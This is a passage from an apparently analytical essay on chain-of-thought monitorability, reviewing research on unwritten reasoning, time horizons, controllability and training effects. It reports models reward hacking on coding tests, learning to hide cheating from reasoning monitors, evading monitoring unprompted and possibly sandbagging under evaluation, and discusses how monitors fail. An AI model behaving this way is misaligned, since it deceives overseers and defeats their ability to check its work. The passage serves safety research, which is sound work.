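An overseer may be less interested in whether the text is complete than in whether it gives away a particular kind of behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures this with 13 evaluations in 24 environments, which are of three kinds:

- Intervention tests change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and ask whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer.
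- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a physics question that requires a certain theorem, and ask whether the monitor can tell which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests ask whether the monitor can predict a measurable feature of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

The score, called g-mean², multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity.

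Sensitivity is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25.

Intervention tests have an extra difficulty, because nobody can observe which individual answers a hint changed. OpenAI's researchers estimate the minimum share from the rates at which the model gives the hinted answer with the hint (p₁) and without it (p₀):

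minimum share influenced = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

If the model chooses C 50% of the time with the hint and 20% of the time without it, the hint must account for at least (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.5, or 60%, of the C answers. If the monitor detects the hint's influence in 30% of the C answers, its sensitivity is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. This calculation can overestimate the monitor's sensitivity because the hint may have influenced more answers than the minimum. Bürger and colleagues add that such experiments rarely show for certain that a hint had no influence, which makes specificity hard to measure.

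Chance can also distort the score. When a hint has no effect, random variation still makes p₁ look higher than p₀ about half the time, and the monitor then loses marks for missing an influence that never existed. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) correct for this by using 60% of the samples to decide whether a question shows a real effect and the other 40% to compute the score. The correction removed an apparent fall in monitorability late in one of OpenAI's training runs.

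OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable, and that reading the chain of thought worked much better than reading only actions and final outputs in almost every setting. Models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. Asking a model afterwards whether it had used the hint also helped, especially if it had reasoned only briefly at first. Most of that gain came from reading its reasoning about the follow-up question rather than its reply. But monitorability was very low on one test of whether models tell users what they want to hear. Duzan and Cooper Stickland put OpenAI's overall scores at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. On the same measure, casual influences in their four settings scored 0.16, 0.49, 0.18 and 0.81, so a good average can hide kinds of influence that a monitor mostly misses.

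OpenAI trained a family of models whose initial training used amounts of computation that differed by a factor of about 100, and compared them at equal capability. The finding most relevant to bounded designs is that a smaller model that reasoned at length could generally match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. This is consistent with larger networks being able to do more work before each word. The smaller model needs more computation to answer, and may be slightly less capable than the larger model would be with the same computation. OpenAI calls this tradeoff the monitorability tax. The result supports building with small components, although OpenAI trained each model only once and measured capability only in mathematics, science and coding.

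### What follows for claim 1

Claim 1 holds for some combinations of model and task and fails for others. It has good support where the task is too hard for the model to do without writing, and little where the model already knows the answer. A builder therefore can't establish it once for a whole system, but needs to run an editing test on each component's own subtask and repeat it whenever a better model replaces the old one. Splitting a job into very easy pieces can weaken the claim, because a component is then more likely to be able to do its piece without the steps it writes. This matters less if the piece is small enough for a reviewer to check the output directly.

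Bürger and colleagues' thyroid cases are mainly a problem for claim 2. The written steps did contribute to the diagnosis, but something unwritten helped determine those steps. The designer of an assembled system could withhold the professor's opinion or the airline's reputation from the component that decides, but a patient's sex is harder to withhold because a doctor may need to know it. The designer can instead change that detail, run the system again and compare the results. This reveals the detail's influence without relying on the written reasoning, but somebody has to suspect the right detail first.

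An overseer may not need complete faithfulness. Guan and colleagues point out that a monitor can still follow a long multiplication that leaves out "2 × 2 = 4" if it can supply that step itself. The text must contain whatever the overseer could not supply, in a form the overseer can follow. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore proposes measuring separately whether a person can read and follow the reasoning, to give early warning that monitoring is getting harder.

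Editing tests would be easy to run on an assembled system, because the messages between components are already separate pieces of text. A tester could change a figure in one message and see whether the final result changed accordingly.

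## Measurements of reasoning that models leave unwritten

Researchers test claim 2, that little reasoning goes unwritten, by stopping a model from writing any reasoning and seeing which problems it can still solve. Editing tests can't measure how much a model works out without writing it down.

### Making a model answer at once

The cleanest test of unwritten reasoning allows only one token of output, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. The model has to do all its work while it reads the question and picks that token, so its number of layers limits how many steps it can do in sequence. Tasks with longer answers are harder to interpret because the model can work things out in the answer itself. When it writes a program, for example, it may make decisions in the early lines that later lines depend on.

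Reasoning models normally write a chain of thought before answering, so testers measuring unwritten reasoning have to get them to skip it. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* described how researchers did this with what was then OpenAI's newest model. They set its reasoning effort to low and told it to work in "immediate-recall mode", without planning or checking, and to put its final answer in the first token. The model complied almost every time.

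Scores also need a correction for luck. On a question with four options, a model that knows nothing gets 25% right, so researchers rescale accuracy to make guessing worth zero:

corrected accuracy = (raw accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

A raw score of 62.5% becomes (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 50%.

### From success rates to a time horizon

*Think Fast* (2026) turned such scores into an unwritten time horizon, which is the time a person needs for tasks that a model solves half the time without writing any reasoning. It used more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks, along with estimates of how long each question takes a person. The method gives every benchmark equal weight and fits a curve that amounts to

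success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ˢ),

where t is the human time, h is the horizon, and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half. A model that solved 90% of one-minute tasks, 50% of four-minute tasks and 10% of 16-minute tasks would have a horizon of four minutes.

The time a person needs for a task puts very different tasks on one scale, but it is only a rough guide to how hard they are for a network. A person might need ten minutes to look up a chemistry fact that the network learned in training, but less than a minute to solve a small number puzzle that the network can't solve without writing out its reasoning.

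The horizon doubled about once a year in models released between 2019 and April 2026, reaching about three minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. *Think Fast* gives a median forecast that horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028 and projects about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

### GPT-6 Astra and the missing long tasks

Astra seems to have passed the first of those marks within months. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote that it appeared to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head" (TNW, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, 2026). The *Think Fast* researchers then ran it on 37 of their benchmarks. It scored 77% on competition mathematics, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5, and 92% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual pattern puzzles, compared with 28%. On Sally-Anne questions, which ask where a person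 will look for an object that was moved in their absence, it scored 99%, compared with 59%. It also followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake.

Some of the gain may come from the new prompt, which the researchers had not used with earlier models, though they doubt it affects their analysis. Astra still did badly on some puzzles that people finish quickly, solving 15% of KenKen puzzles (small arithmetic grids) and 31% of sudokus.

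These results made the horizon hard to calculate. Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, so those benchmarks could not show where it would start to fail. The suite also had few long tasks. Many of Astra's failures were on short tasks, so its success rate hardly fell as the time a person would need increased. The curve fitted to the real results alone gives a horizon of 2.5 hours and a slope, s, of only 0.28. It implies that Astra would solve 80% of one-minute tasks and about 27% of tasks that take a person 96 hours.

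The researchers did not believe this, so they added ten hypothetical benchmarks, with tasks of two to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every question. They also tried leaving out the benchmarks that had become too easy.

| Results included | Time at which Astra solves 80% | Time at which Astra solves 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Real benchmarks only | 1 minute | 2.5 hours (95% interval from 13 minutes, with no upper limit) |
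| Real benchmarks plus ten hypothetical failures | 1.5 minutes | 19 minutes (8 minutes to 1 hour) |
| Real benchmarks without the ones that had become too easy | Not given | 9 minutes |

They concluded that the horizon lies between eight minutes and one hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. They defended the hypothetical failures by arguing that it would be surprising if Astra could do very long tasks without writing, and that a suite with longer versions of the puzzles Astra already fails would produce many scores of zero.

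Commenters objected that the fitted curve doesn't predict zeros and asked what other evidence supported the assumption. One thought Astra might well solve about half of new tasks lasting two to four hours. That commenter preferred to say that Astra has no well-defined horizon, but that if it had one, it would probably be above eight minutes. The researchers replied that they could learn little from the curve when a model gets nearly everything right on so many benchmarks. They also showed that the result doesn't require failures at two hours, because three hypothetical benchmarks at 32, 64 and 128 hours would lower their median estimate from about seven hours to one.

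The objection casts much more doubt on the upper limit than on the lower one. The researchers varied the number of hypothetical benchmarks from one to 20 and the length of the shortest from one hour to 32 hours. The lower limit was always at least six minutes, but the median ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. With only one hypothetical benchmark, the upper limit was 219 hours. An overseer who wants to know how much reasoning a model could leave unwritten needs the upper limit, and only real tests with long tasks can provide it.

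A single horizon also hides large differences between tasks. The researchers could fit a usable horizon to 16 of the benchmarks individually. These horizons ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for detecting sabotage from a record of an agent's actions, and half were under three minutes.

At one doubling a year, going from three minutes to 19 would take more than two and a half years. But the intervals for GPT-5.5 and Astra overlap, so the size of the jump is uncertain. The rise in scores on the same questions is better evidence that the ability to reason without writing it out grew sharply. One possible cause is recurrent depth, which OpenAI reportedly used for part of Astra.

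### The AI Security Institute's study

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) draws on that testing and reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

One of those properties is the need to write out reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests managed problems of about six minutes. Both times are estimates of how hard the problems are.

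*Think Fast* reports 24 minutes for competition mathematics alone, with an interval from 17 to 41, and cites an earlier AISI estimate of 30 minutes. The measurements agree fairly well that Astra can silently do mathematics that would take a person tens of minutes. The exact number depends partly on which person is timed. Someone who doesn't train for competitions would need longer for the same problems, so the model's horizon would look longer.

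AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. AISI limits this finding to models explicitly told to leave something out, and gives no figure for how often models do so in ordinary use. This ability matters more if a model can also do the omitted step silently, because it may then lose nothing by leaving the step out of the text. Otherwise, it loses the benefit of that step.

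Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. If a model deliberately did worse in tests, its measured horizon would be shorter than its true one. There is no evidence that Astra did this, but the possibility is another reason to treat a measured horizon as a minimum.

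AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. It sees no sign that these trends will reverse on their own.

### Filler tokens

A model can sometimes do better if it processes more text before it answers, even when the text is meaningless. In 2024 Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers on problems such as deciding whether any three entries in a list add up to zero. With a row of dots before the answer, the transformers solved problems they could not solve when answering immediately. But they learned to use the dots only with special training, and Lanham and colleagues had found in 2023 that dots did not improve an ordinary language model's answers.

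Astra benefits from filler, though the testers did not specially train it to. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, researchers added the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to the end of each question. On competition mathematics, ten numbers raised Astra's accuracy by about 2 percentage points, 100 raised it by 9.5, and 500 raised it by 12.4. Adding 1,000 gave no further gain. Astra failed 23% of the problems without filler, so adding 500 numbers eliminated more than half of its failures.

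Filler probably helps because it lets the network do more calculations in parallel, though it doesn't let any single calculation run for more steps. The network might test a different case of a problem at each extra token, then compare the results in a later layer.

Filler helped much less on other tasks. On graduate-level science questions, 500 filler tokens raised accuracy by 3.7 points. On a set of numerical questions about strategic scheming, ten filler tokens lowered accuracy by 14 points.

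These results make claim 2 harder to establish, because a test in which nothing follows the question can underestimate how much a model reasons silently in real use. Real prompts often contain long instructions, formatting rules and old messages. Some of that text might have the same effect as the counting tokens, although the experiment did not test this. A builder should therefore measure each component with a prompt as long as the one it will receive in use.

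The other difficulty is that a depth limit doesn't restrict parallel work, so a component could stay within its limit and still solve more problems without writing out its reasoning, because its prompt had grown longer. A monitor couldn't detect the extra work by reading the text, because the text is only numbers in order.

### How a network adds two numbers

Success rates show that a model solved a problem silently, but researchers have to look inside the network to find out how. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced which internal patterns influenced one another while Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, answered simple prompts. They then suppressed or changed some of those patterns to check that those changes had the expected effects.

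One prompt asked for 36 + 59. At school, people learn to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The answer is 95. The model did something else, using two routes at the same time:

- One route estimated the size of the answer from the approximate sizes of the two numbers, and put it somewhere near 92.
- The other used only the final digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

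The numbers ending in 5 near 92 are 85, 95 and 105. The closest is 95, so combining the two routes gives the right answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1. That is a correct way to do the sum, but it isn't how the model did it. The model probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and separately learned to add by the two-route method because that helped it predict the next token. Nothing suggests that it was trying to hide anything.

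The difference could still mislead a reviewer about which mistakes to expect. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. With the two-route method, an estimate that was too high, at 101, would give 105, the closest number ending in 5. A reviewer who believed the model's explanation would have no reason to look for that error.

Claude gave this explanation only after answering, so the example is better evidence about claim 2 than about claim 1. Even for a sum that a child can do on paper, a model may use unwritten computation that doesn't resemble the child's method. In cognitive emulation, a component that computes this way would contain Magic, which the builders would have to track.

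Evidence from inside models trained to reason at length is less detailed. For example, Li, Ma and colleagues linked one internal pattern in DeepSeek-14B to the model's verdicts on security flaws, but they didn't provide a step-by-step account like the one for addition.

### Ability, use and planning

A horizon measures what a model can do when testers forbid it to write. It doesn't show that the model leaves the same work unwritten when it is free to write. As long as models tend to write out steps they could do silently, a monitor can see more of their reasoning than the horizon would suggest. Evidence that models do leave reasoning unwritten when free to write has to come from other experiments, such as the thyroid cases, in which details of a patient's record influenced a diagnosis without appearing among the stated reasons.

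The habit is valuable because monitors miss much more when they can't read an agent's reasoning. In one of the *Think Fast* tasks, Astra monitored for sabotage, with a threshold that limited false alarms to 1.5%. It caught 99% of the sabotage when it could read both the reasoning and the actions, but 54% when it could see only the actions.

A horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Success falls off gradually beyond it, so it also isn't the limit of what the model can do. Even the curve with ten hypothetical failures, which puts Astra's horizon at 19 minutes, implies that Astra would solve about a quarter of two-hour tasks. A builder who wants to rule out unwritten reasoning of a certain kind needs to know the difficulty at which the model almost never succeeds, and the existing benchmarks can't measure that.

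It is also unclear how far the results apply to planning. A competition problem states everything the solver needs and has one correct answer. To mislead an overseer over several days, an agent would have to guess what the overseer will look at, wait for an opportunity and adapt when something unexpected happens. A model could be very good at competition problems and poor at this kind of planning. The *Think Fast* suite does include open-ended questions about strategic scheming, which are closer to planning. Astra scored 85% on them and GPT-5.5 scored 36%. But Astra's run covered only 97 of these questions, the questions allow answers longer than one token, and the horizon estimated from them is too uncertain to use.

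An agent can't combine several short stretches of unwritten reasoning into one long one, because it can't carry its conclusions far without text or a lasting memory. But it could repeat the same short reasoning whenever it needed to. If it could work out in a single run that nobody checks the backup server, it would never have to write this down, because it could work it out again at the next step. A monitor would then have to detect the pattern in the agent's actions.

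### Choosing components by their horizon

These measurements should also apply to components built on similar networks, which is awkward for designs that split work into small steps. In Ought's review of medical studies, checking whether one paper describes a randomised trial might take a person a few minutes. If that step is like the tasks on which Astra does well, a component built on Astra could do it without writing out any reasoning. Reviewers would then have to check the output directly, which is practical for whether a trial was randomised but much harder for its risk of bias.

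A builder could instead use a weaker network for the steps where the reasoning matters most, and make those steps too long for the network to do silently. A general horizon is a poor basis for this choice because horizons differ between benchmarks. A network that can silently do 15 seconds of KenKen may be able to silently do hours of another task. The builder would have to test the network on the component's own subtask, with and without written reasoning, and use the results to decide how large to make the subtask.

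Each model upgrade could change that result. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models that predict text better after pretraining can also do more reasoning without writing it down. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) wants all leading developers to publish how these two abilities are related in their own models. Before putting a new model into a system, a builder could use those figures to estimate how much unwritten reasoning it might do.

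## How training changes legible reasoning

Models pick up a readable style from human text, but later training may not preserve it. A builder who measures a component's unwritten reasoning therefore can't assume that the result will hold after more training.

### Why rewarding results changes the text

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the algorithm changes the weights after each attempt in proportion to

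(R − b) × Σ ∇ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Here R is the attempt's score and b is the average score of similar attempts. The sum covers every token the model wrote, and each term is the change in the weights that would most increase that token's probability. If an attempt scores above average, the update pushes up the probability of all its tokens, in the chain of thought as well as in the answer. Nobody supervises the reasoning directly, but training shapes it through its contribution to a rewarded answer, as Korbak and colleagues explain.

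The reward formula does not include readability. Suppose a model working on a company's accounts sometimes writes "subtract the March refunds from gross sales" and sometimes "gr − Mref". If both lead to the right answer equally often, training does not favor either. If the developer also penalizes the model for every token, training favors the shorthand, and after many such changes an outsider might not be able to follow the text.

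Leaving the reasoning ungraded also has an advantage, which OpenAI pointed out in its work on monitorability. The model gains nothing by making its reasoning look good, and training favours whatever text is useful. A model that needs a written plan to cheat will therefore tend to write one.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on how training affects legibility overall. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that training on problems with checkable answers can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor, even without rewarding the model for that. Monitorability improved less when training allowed longer reasoning, even where performance improved, and it barely improved when the training problems were too hard. The gains seem to come partly from the models settling into narrower, more predictable ways of reasoning.

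The same study examined attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier tokens. In the more monitorable models, the reasoning and the answer both attended more to the question, but the answer often attended less to the reasoning. Attention is only a rough guide to what a network uses, but the pattern suggests that a monitor can become more successful even if the answer doesn't depend more on the written steps (claim 1).

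### Penalising reasoning that looks bad

If a monitor can spot cheating in a model's reasoning, an obvious next step is to penalise the model for the cheating it finds. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on a reasoning model that was learning to program. The model had learned to pass tests without solving the problem, for example by ending the test program before it could record a failure. GPT-4o, a weaker model used as the monitor, caught 60% of this reward hacking when it read only the model's actions and 95% when it could also read the reasoning.

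Baker and colleagues then added the monitor's verdict on the model's reasoning to the training score. The model learned to leave its intentions out of its written reasoning and continued to cheat. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* calls such reasoning "obfuscated", meaning that it accompanies bad behaviour but no longer lets the monitor detect it.

Suppose an agent earns one point for passing its tests, which it does 40% of the time when it works honestly and 90% of the time when it cheats. The developer subtracts a point whenever a monitor flags the agent's reasoning, and the monitor flags 95% of the cases where the agent writes down its plan to cheat.

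| What the agent does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.40 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 0.90 |

At first the agent may rarely cheat without revealing it in its written reasoning, so the penalty makes honest work more common and the developer sees an improvement. But once the agent cheats silently in some attempts, training favours those attempts over all others. A better monitor doesn't help if it can only read what the agent writes, so the developer would have to keep cheating from earning more reward than honest work.

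The harm comes from the conflict between the two rewards, so not all feedback on reasoning should have this effect. Rewarding a model for reasoning in English instead of a mixture of languages barely reduces its task performance, so the model can satisfy both rewards without misrepresenting its reasoning. The danger is greatest when the developer penalises text that describes a way to earn a high score.

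### Training on outputs alone

After that experiment, OpenAI's researchers proposed a compromise: developers could still train against a monitor, but only one that reads the model's outputs, not its chain of thought. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this training can still obfuscate the model's reasoning, and identifies two causes.

One way training can change legible reasoning is through generalisation. The same network produces the reasoning and the output, so a habit learned in one may spread to the other. For example, if a developer trains a model never to mention a customer's debts in its letters, the model may also stop mentioning them in its reasoning, even when they influence the letter.

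The other cause follows from the update formula. The model's reasoning influences the output it writes afterward. If reasoning that avoids mentioning debts tends to lead to letters that also avoid mentioning them, attempts with such reasoning score above average. The algorithm then reinforces every token in those attempts, including the reasoning, even though the monitor never saw it.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* tests a remedy for each cause and reports a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training. The designer of an assembled system can guard against the spread of habits by using separate networks to write the reasoning and the output. But reinforcement can still reach the reasoning if both networks train on the same final score. In the MONA loan experiment, this kind of joint training led the first step to convey nationality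 through tone. The designer would also have to keep the output penalty from affecting the reasoning network.

A developer with a firm rule against grading reasoning may still break it by mistake. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during reinforcement learning. It found no clear fall in their monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. This finding is mildly reassuring about small amounts of training pressure on reasoning. Because such accidents can happen, outsiders who rely on a developer's policy need evidence that the developer followed it.

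### Testing whether models can control their reasoning

Controllability is how far a model can change what it writes in its chain of thought when told to. A model with very low controllability might be unable to conceal a plan even under pressure to do so.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, introduced CoT-Control, a test of how well models can control their written reasoning. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters, to add a given word to every sentence, or to avoid words likely to come up in solving the problem. One task is to reason about genetics without writing "chromosome". The controllability score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

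Scores across the 13 reasoning models tested ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models could usually follow such instructions much better in their final outputs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, complied 61.9% of the time in its final outputs but 2.7% of the time in its reasoning. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so they had evidently understood it.

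OpenAI found the low scores reassuring, because a model that can't avoid one word seems unlikely to manage the much harder task of planning sabotage while writing something innocent. Telling models that somebody was monitoring them raised their scores by at most about four percentage points. The researchers also used an automated search to find prompts that raised controllability, but these prompts worked poorly on new kinds of instruction.

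Two other results suggested that controllability would stay low. Models had less control over their reasoning when they reasoned for longer, and more reinforcement learning seemed to reduce that control. One small open model's controllability score fell by more than a factor of ten during training on mathematics. Larger models had somewhat more control, though the effect weakened at the largest sizes.

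These scores are incomplete evidence of safety. A model could keep a harmful plan out of its text without fine control over its vocabulary. It might only need to write a plausible excuse for the action it was going to take, and training data contains many more excuses than essays without capital letters. The test also measures whether a model obeys a user's instruction, but the worrying case is a model that hides something for its own reasons. OpenAI acknowledges that the tasks are stand-ins for that case and could overestimate or underestimate controllability. It adds that nobody knew why the scores were low or whether they would stay low, and recommends the test as an early warning.

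### The rise in controllability

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares how often three models could control their chains of thought when those chains were between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.5 Thinking controlled 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol controlled 16.1%, and Astra controlled 60.9%. Comparing chains of similar length is sensible because longer ones are harder to control, but it probably understates the change in practice, since Astra also tends to write shorter chains.

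OpenAI tested how much Astra could hide with this control by giving it mathematical side tasks to work on without alerting a monitor. Astra solved them, but a monitor looking for irrelevant mathematics detected the work every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't conceal long reasoning inside innocent text, and that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need no written reasoning. Detection was easier in this test because the monitor had a specific target. An agent can also write down useful but innocent facts, such as when the night shift changes, and work out what to do with them without writing that reasoning down.

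Astra sometimes tried to evade monitoring merely because it knew somebody was monitoring it, which GPT-5.6 Sol had not done. This weakens one reason for comfort about CoT-Control, that models follow instructions to hide things but have shown little inclination to do so unprompted.

### OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle

In November 2026 Pachocki and colleagues examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect monitorability. They used two proxies: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control the one it writes. Lower perplexity and some changes in architecture increased what models could do without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over their chains of thought.

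Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of n tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Raising those probabilities to one half would lower its perplexity to 2. Perplexity scores are comparable only when the models predict the same text and split it into the same tokens.

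Models that get better at predicting human writing should also get better at reasoning without writing out the steps, because writers sometimes leave out the thinking that led to their words. For example, a textbook may go from an equation straight to its solution. A network can predict that solution well only if it already knows the answer or can work through the missing steps before writing the next token. Pretraining therefore rewards silent reasoning wherever people skipped steps, and a developer can't easily prevent this while still training the model to predict human writing well.

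draganover collects evidence that the relationship survives later training, because the perplexity of a base model is strongly correlated with what its fine-tuned descendants can do without writing. A correlation across models doesn't show what would happen if a developer changed perplexity and nothing else, since better predictors also tend to be larger and to learn from more data. A builder choosing among existing models can still use the correlation as a warning.

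The reinforcement learning finding appears to contradict the March result, but both could be true if the effect depends on what the training rewards. The small open model had trained only on mathematics, where following style instructions was not rewarded. Training that covers many kinds of work might reward a model for following detailed instructions, and this habit could spread to its chain of thought. Model-generated data might have a similar effect if it includes reasoning that earlier models wrote to follow instructions. These explanations are guesses, but they fit the rise in controllability from GPT-5.5 to Astra better than the expectation that more training would keep it low.

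Pachocki and colleagues call both proxies imperfect but conclude that together the two trends indicate that scaling up models will make them harder to monitor through their chains of thought. This seems right about what models could hide, but how much they will hide depends on their inclinations, which neither proxy measures.

The two findings also suggest a tradeoff for developers. A developer that stopped improving its base models to limit unwritten reasoning would probably rely more on reinforcement learning for progress, which might give its models better control over what they write.

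### Rewarding informative reasoning

Training might also be able to make reasoning easier to monitor. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, start from a quantity called mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a chain of thought C and an output Y, it is

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C),

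where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning and H(Y | C) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose an agent cheats in half its runs, so that a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty about whether it will cheat. If the reasoning always reveals this, it carries one bit of information. If it reads the same in both cases, it carries none. If it allows the reader to be 90% sure each time, it carries about 0.53 bits.

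Anwar and colleagues prove that monitoring requires some mutual information between a model's text and its behavior, but that this is not sufficient. A monitor cannot infer what a model did from text that would be the same whatever it did. Even when the text contains the information, a monitor may fail to extract it, for example because the text uses an unfamiliar shorthand. It may also extract the information but misjudge the behavior, for example by not counting a skipped test as cheating.

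Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. For a single answer to a question, the information is

log₂ p(answer | question, reasoning) − log₂ p(answer | question).

If a model would give an answer with probability 0.2 on the question alone and 0.8 after its reasoning, the reasoning supplied two bits of information about the answer. Scoring reasoning this way requires no labels for good or bad behaviour and no monitor, so the model gets no practice at fooling one. The incentive is also the opposite of the one created by penalising bad-looking text, because an agent about to submit a program that skips its tests scores higher if its reasoning makes that program easier to predict.

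They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways. One had learned to compress its chain of thought, another had been trained against a monitor, and the third had been trained on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models that nobody had deliberately degraded, the method made unsafe responses easier to predict, both for monitors that read the text and for probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. The reasoning also became more relevant to the final answer and more consistent with it.

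Anwar and colleagues had earlier found that this kind of reward could keep reasoning from degenerating even while the model trained against a monitor. Together, these results are good evidence that a loss of monitorability need not be permanent. But the three degraded models are model organisms, and their faults may be easier to reverse than a decline like Astra's, which had no single known cause.

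A model can also earn the reward while making the omissions that hint tests are designed to detect. Reasoning that ends "so the answer is C" predicts the answer almost perfectly, whether or not it mentions the professor who recommended C. Reasoning in a private code could score well too, because the reward depends on improving the model's own predictions. The method therefore helps more with claim 1 than with claim 2, that little reasoning goes unwritten.

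*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* addresses claim 2. It proposes teaching a model to stop at an earlier layer when the next token is easy to predict, which would leave less room for hidden computation at those tokens. But a model needs its later layers least at easy tokens, so the method would have to remove this spare capacity without letting the same hidden computation move to harder tokens.

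### What a design would have to hold fixed

A component's reasoning can become less legible when its base model, architecture, rewards or training data change, so anyone relying on an earlier test of that reasoning has to keep all four the same or repeat the test. Freezing the weights would be the simplest way to do this, and a system of separate parts could still improve through better code and better division of the work. The prompts would still need monitoring, because longer prompts can increase what a component is able to do without writing out its reasoning, even with no further training.

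Builders who froze everything would fall behind if rivals kept improving, so most would probably want rules for safe changes. The experiments support a rule that rewards and penalties on results should not shape the text reviewers rely on. A rule that only bans grading the reasoning directly is weaker, because training on outputs can have the same effect.

Ought's design would avoid part of this problem by never training the whole system on its results. A component trained only to imitate human demonstrations of its own step isn't rewarded for results, so training gives it no incentive to cheat the way OpenAI's programming model did or to hide how it works.

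But Ought also wants people to give feedback on the steps, which directly rewards how a step looks. Lanham warned in 2022 that this could teach a model to disguise its reasoning. The danger depends on how well people can judge the step. If a component only has to say whether a trial was randomised, a reviewer can check its answer against the paper, so the best way to get approval is to answer correctly. If it has to assess a company's prospects in three paragraphs, the reviewer may reward confident prose, and the component could earn approval for an argument that had little to do with how it reached its conclusion. Process feedback is therefore safest for steps whose output people can check without trusting the explanation.

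Avoiding outcome training also doesn't change what the base model can already do. A component trained only to imitate people still becomes able to do more without writing out its reasoning as its perplexity falls. Its training data may also include text from models that other companies trained on outcomes, and the lifecycle study suggests that model-generated data can pass on controllability. A builder who promised never to train on outcomes would therefore have to know where the training text came from, and companies that buy base models from leading developers usually can't find out.

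Some selection on results would remain, because people keep the versions of a product that work. If a company tries 20 ways of arranging its components and keeps the most profitable one, that choice conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of information about what earns money. Reinforcement learning can score millions of attempts, so occasional selection by people should put far less pressure on the text than reinforcement learning does, unless the company automates the search and runs it continuously.

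To test the process-based design directly, researchers could train three copies of one base model on the same subtasks: one from demonstrations alone, one with people's ratings of each step, and one on final results. They could then compare the copies, at equal performance, on controllability and on what each can do without writing out its reasoning. If as much reasoning were hidden in the copy trained on demonstrations as in the copy trained on results, the advantage Ought claims for process supervision would not extend to legibility.

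## What legible reasoning costs in performance

A legible system may need more computation than a comparable end-to-end system to perform equally well. That extra computation is one measure of the capability cost, which is bearable according to claim 6. Another is how much less accurate the legible system is when both use the same amount of computation.

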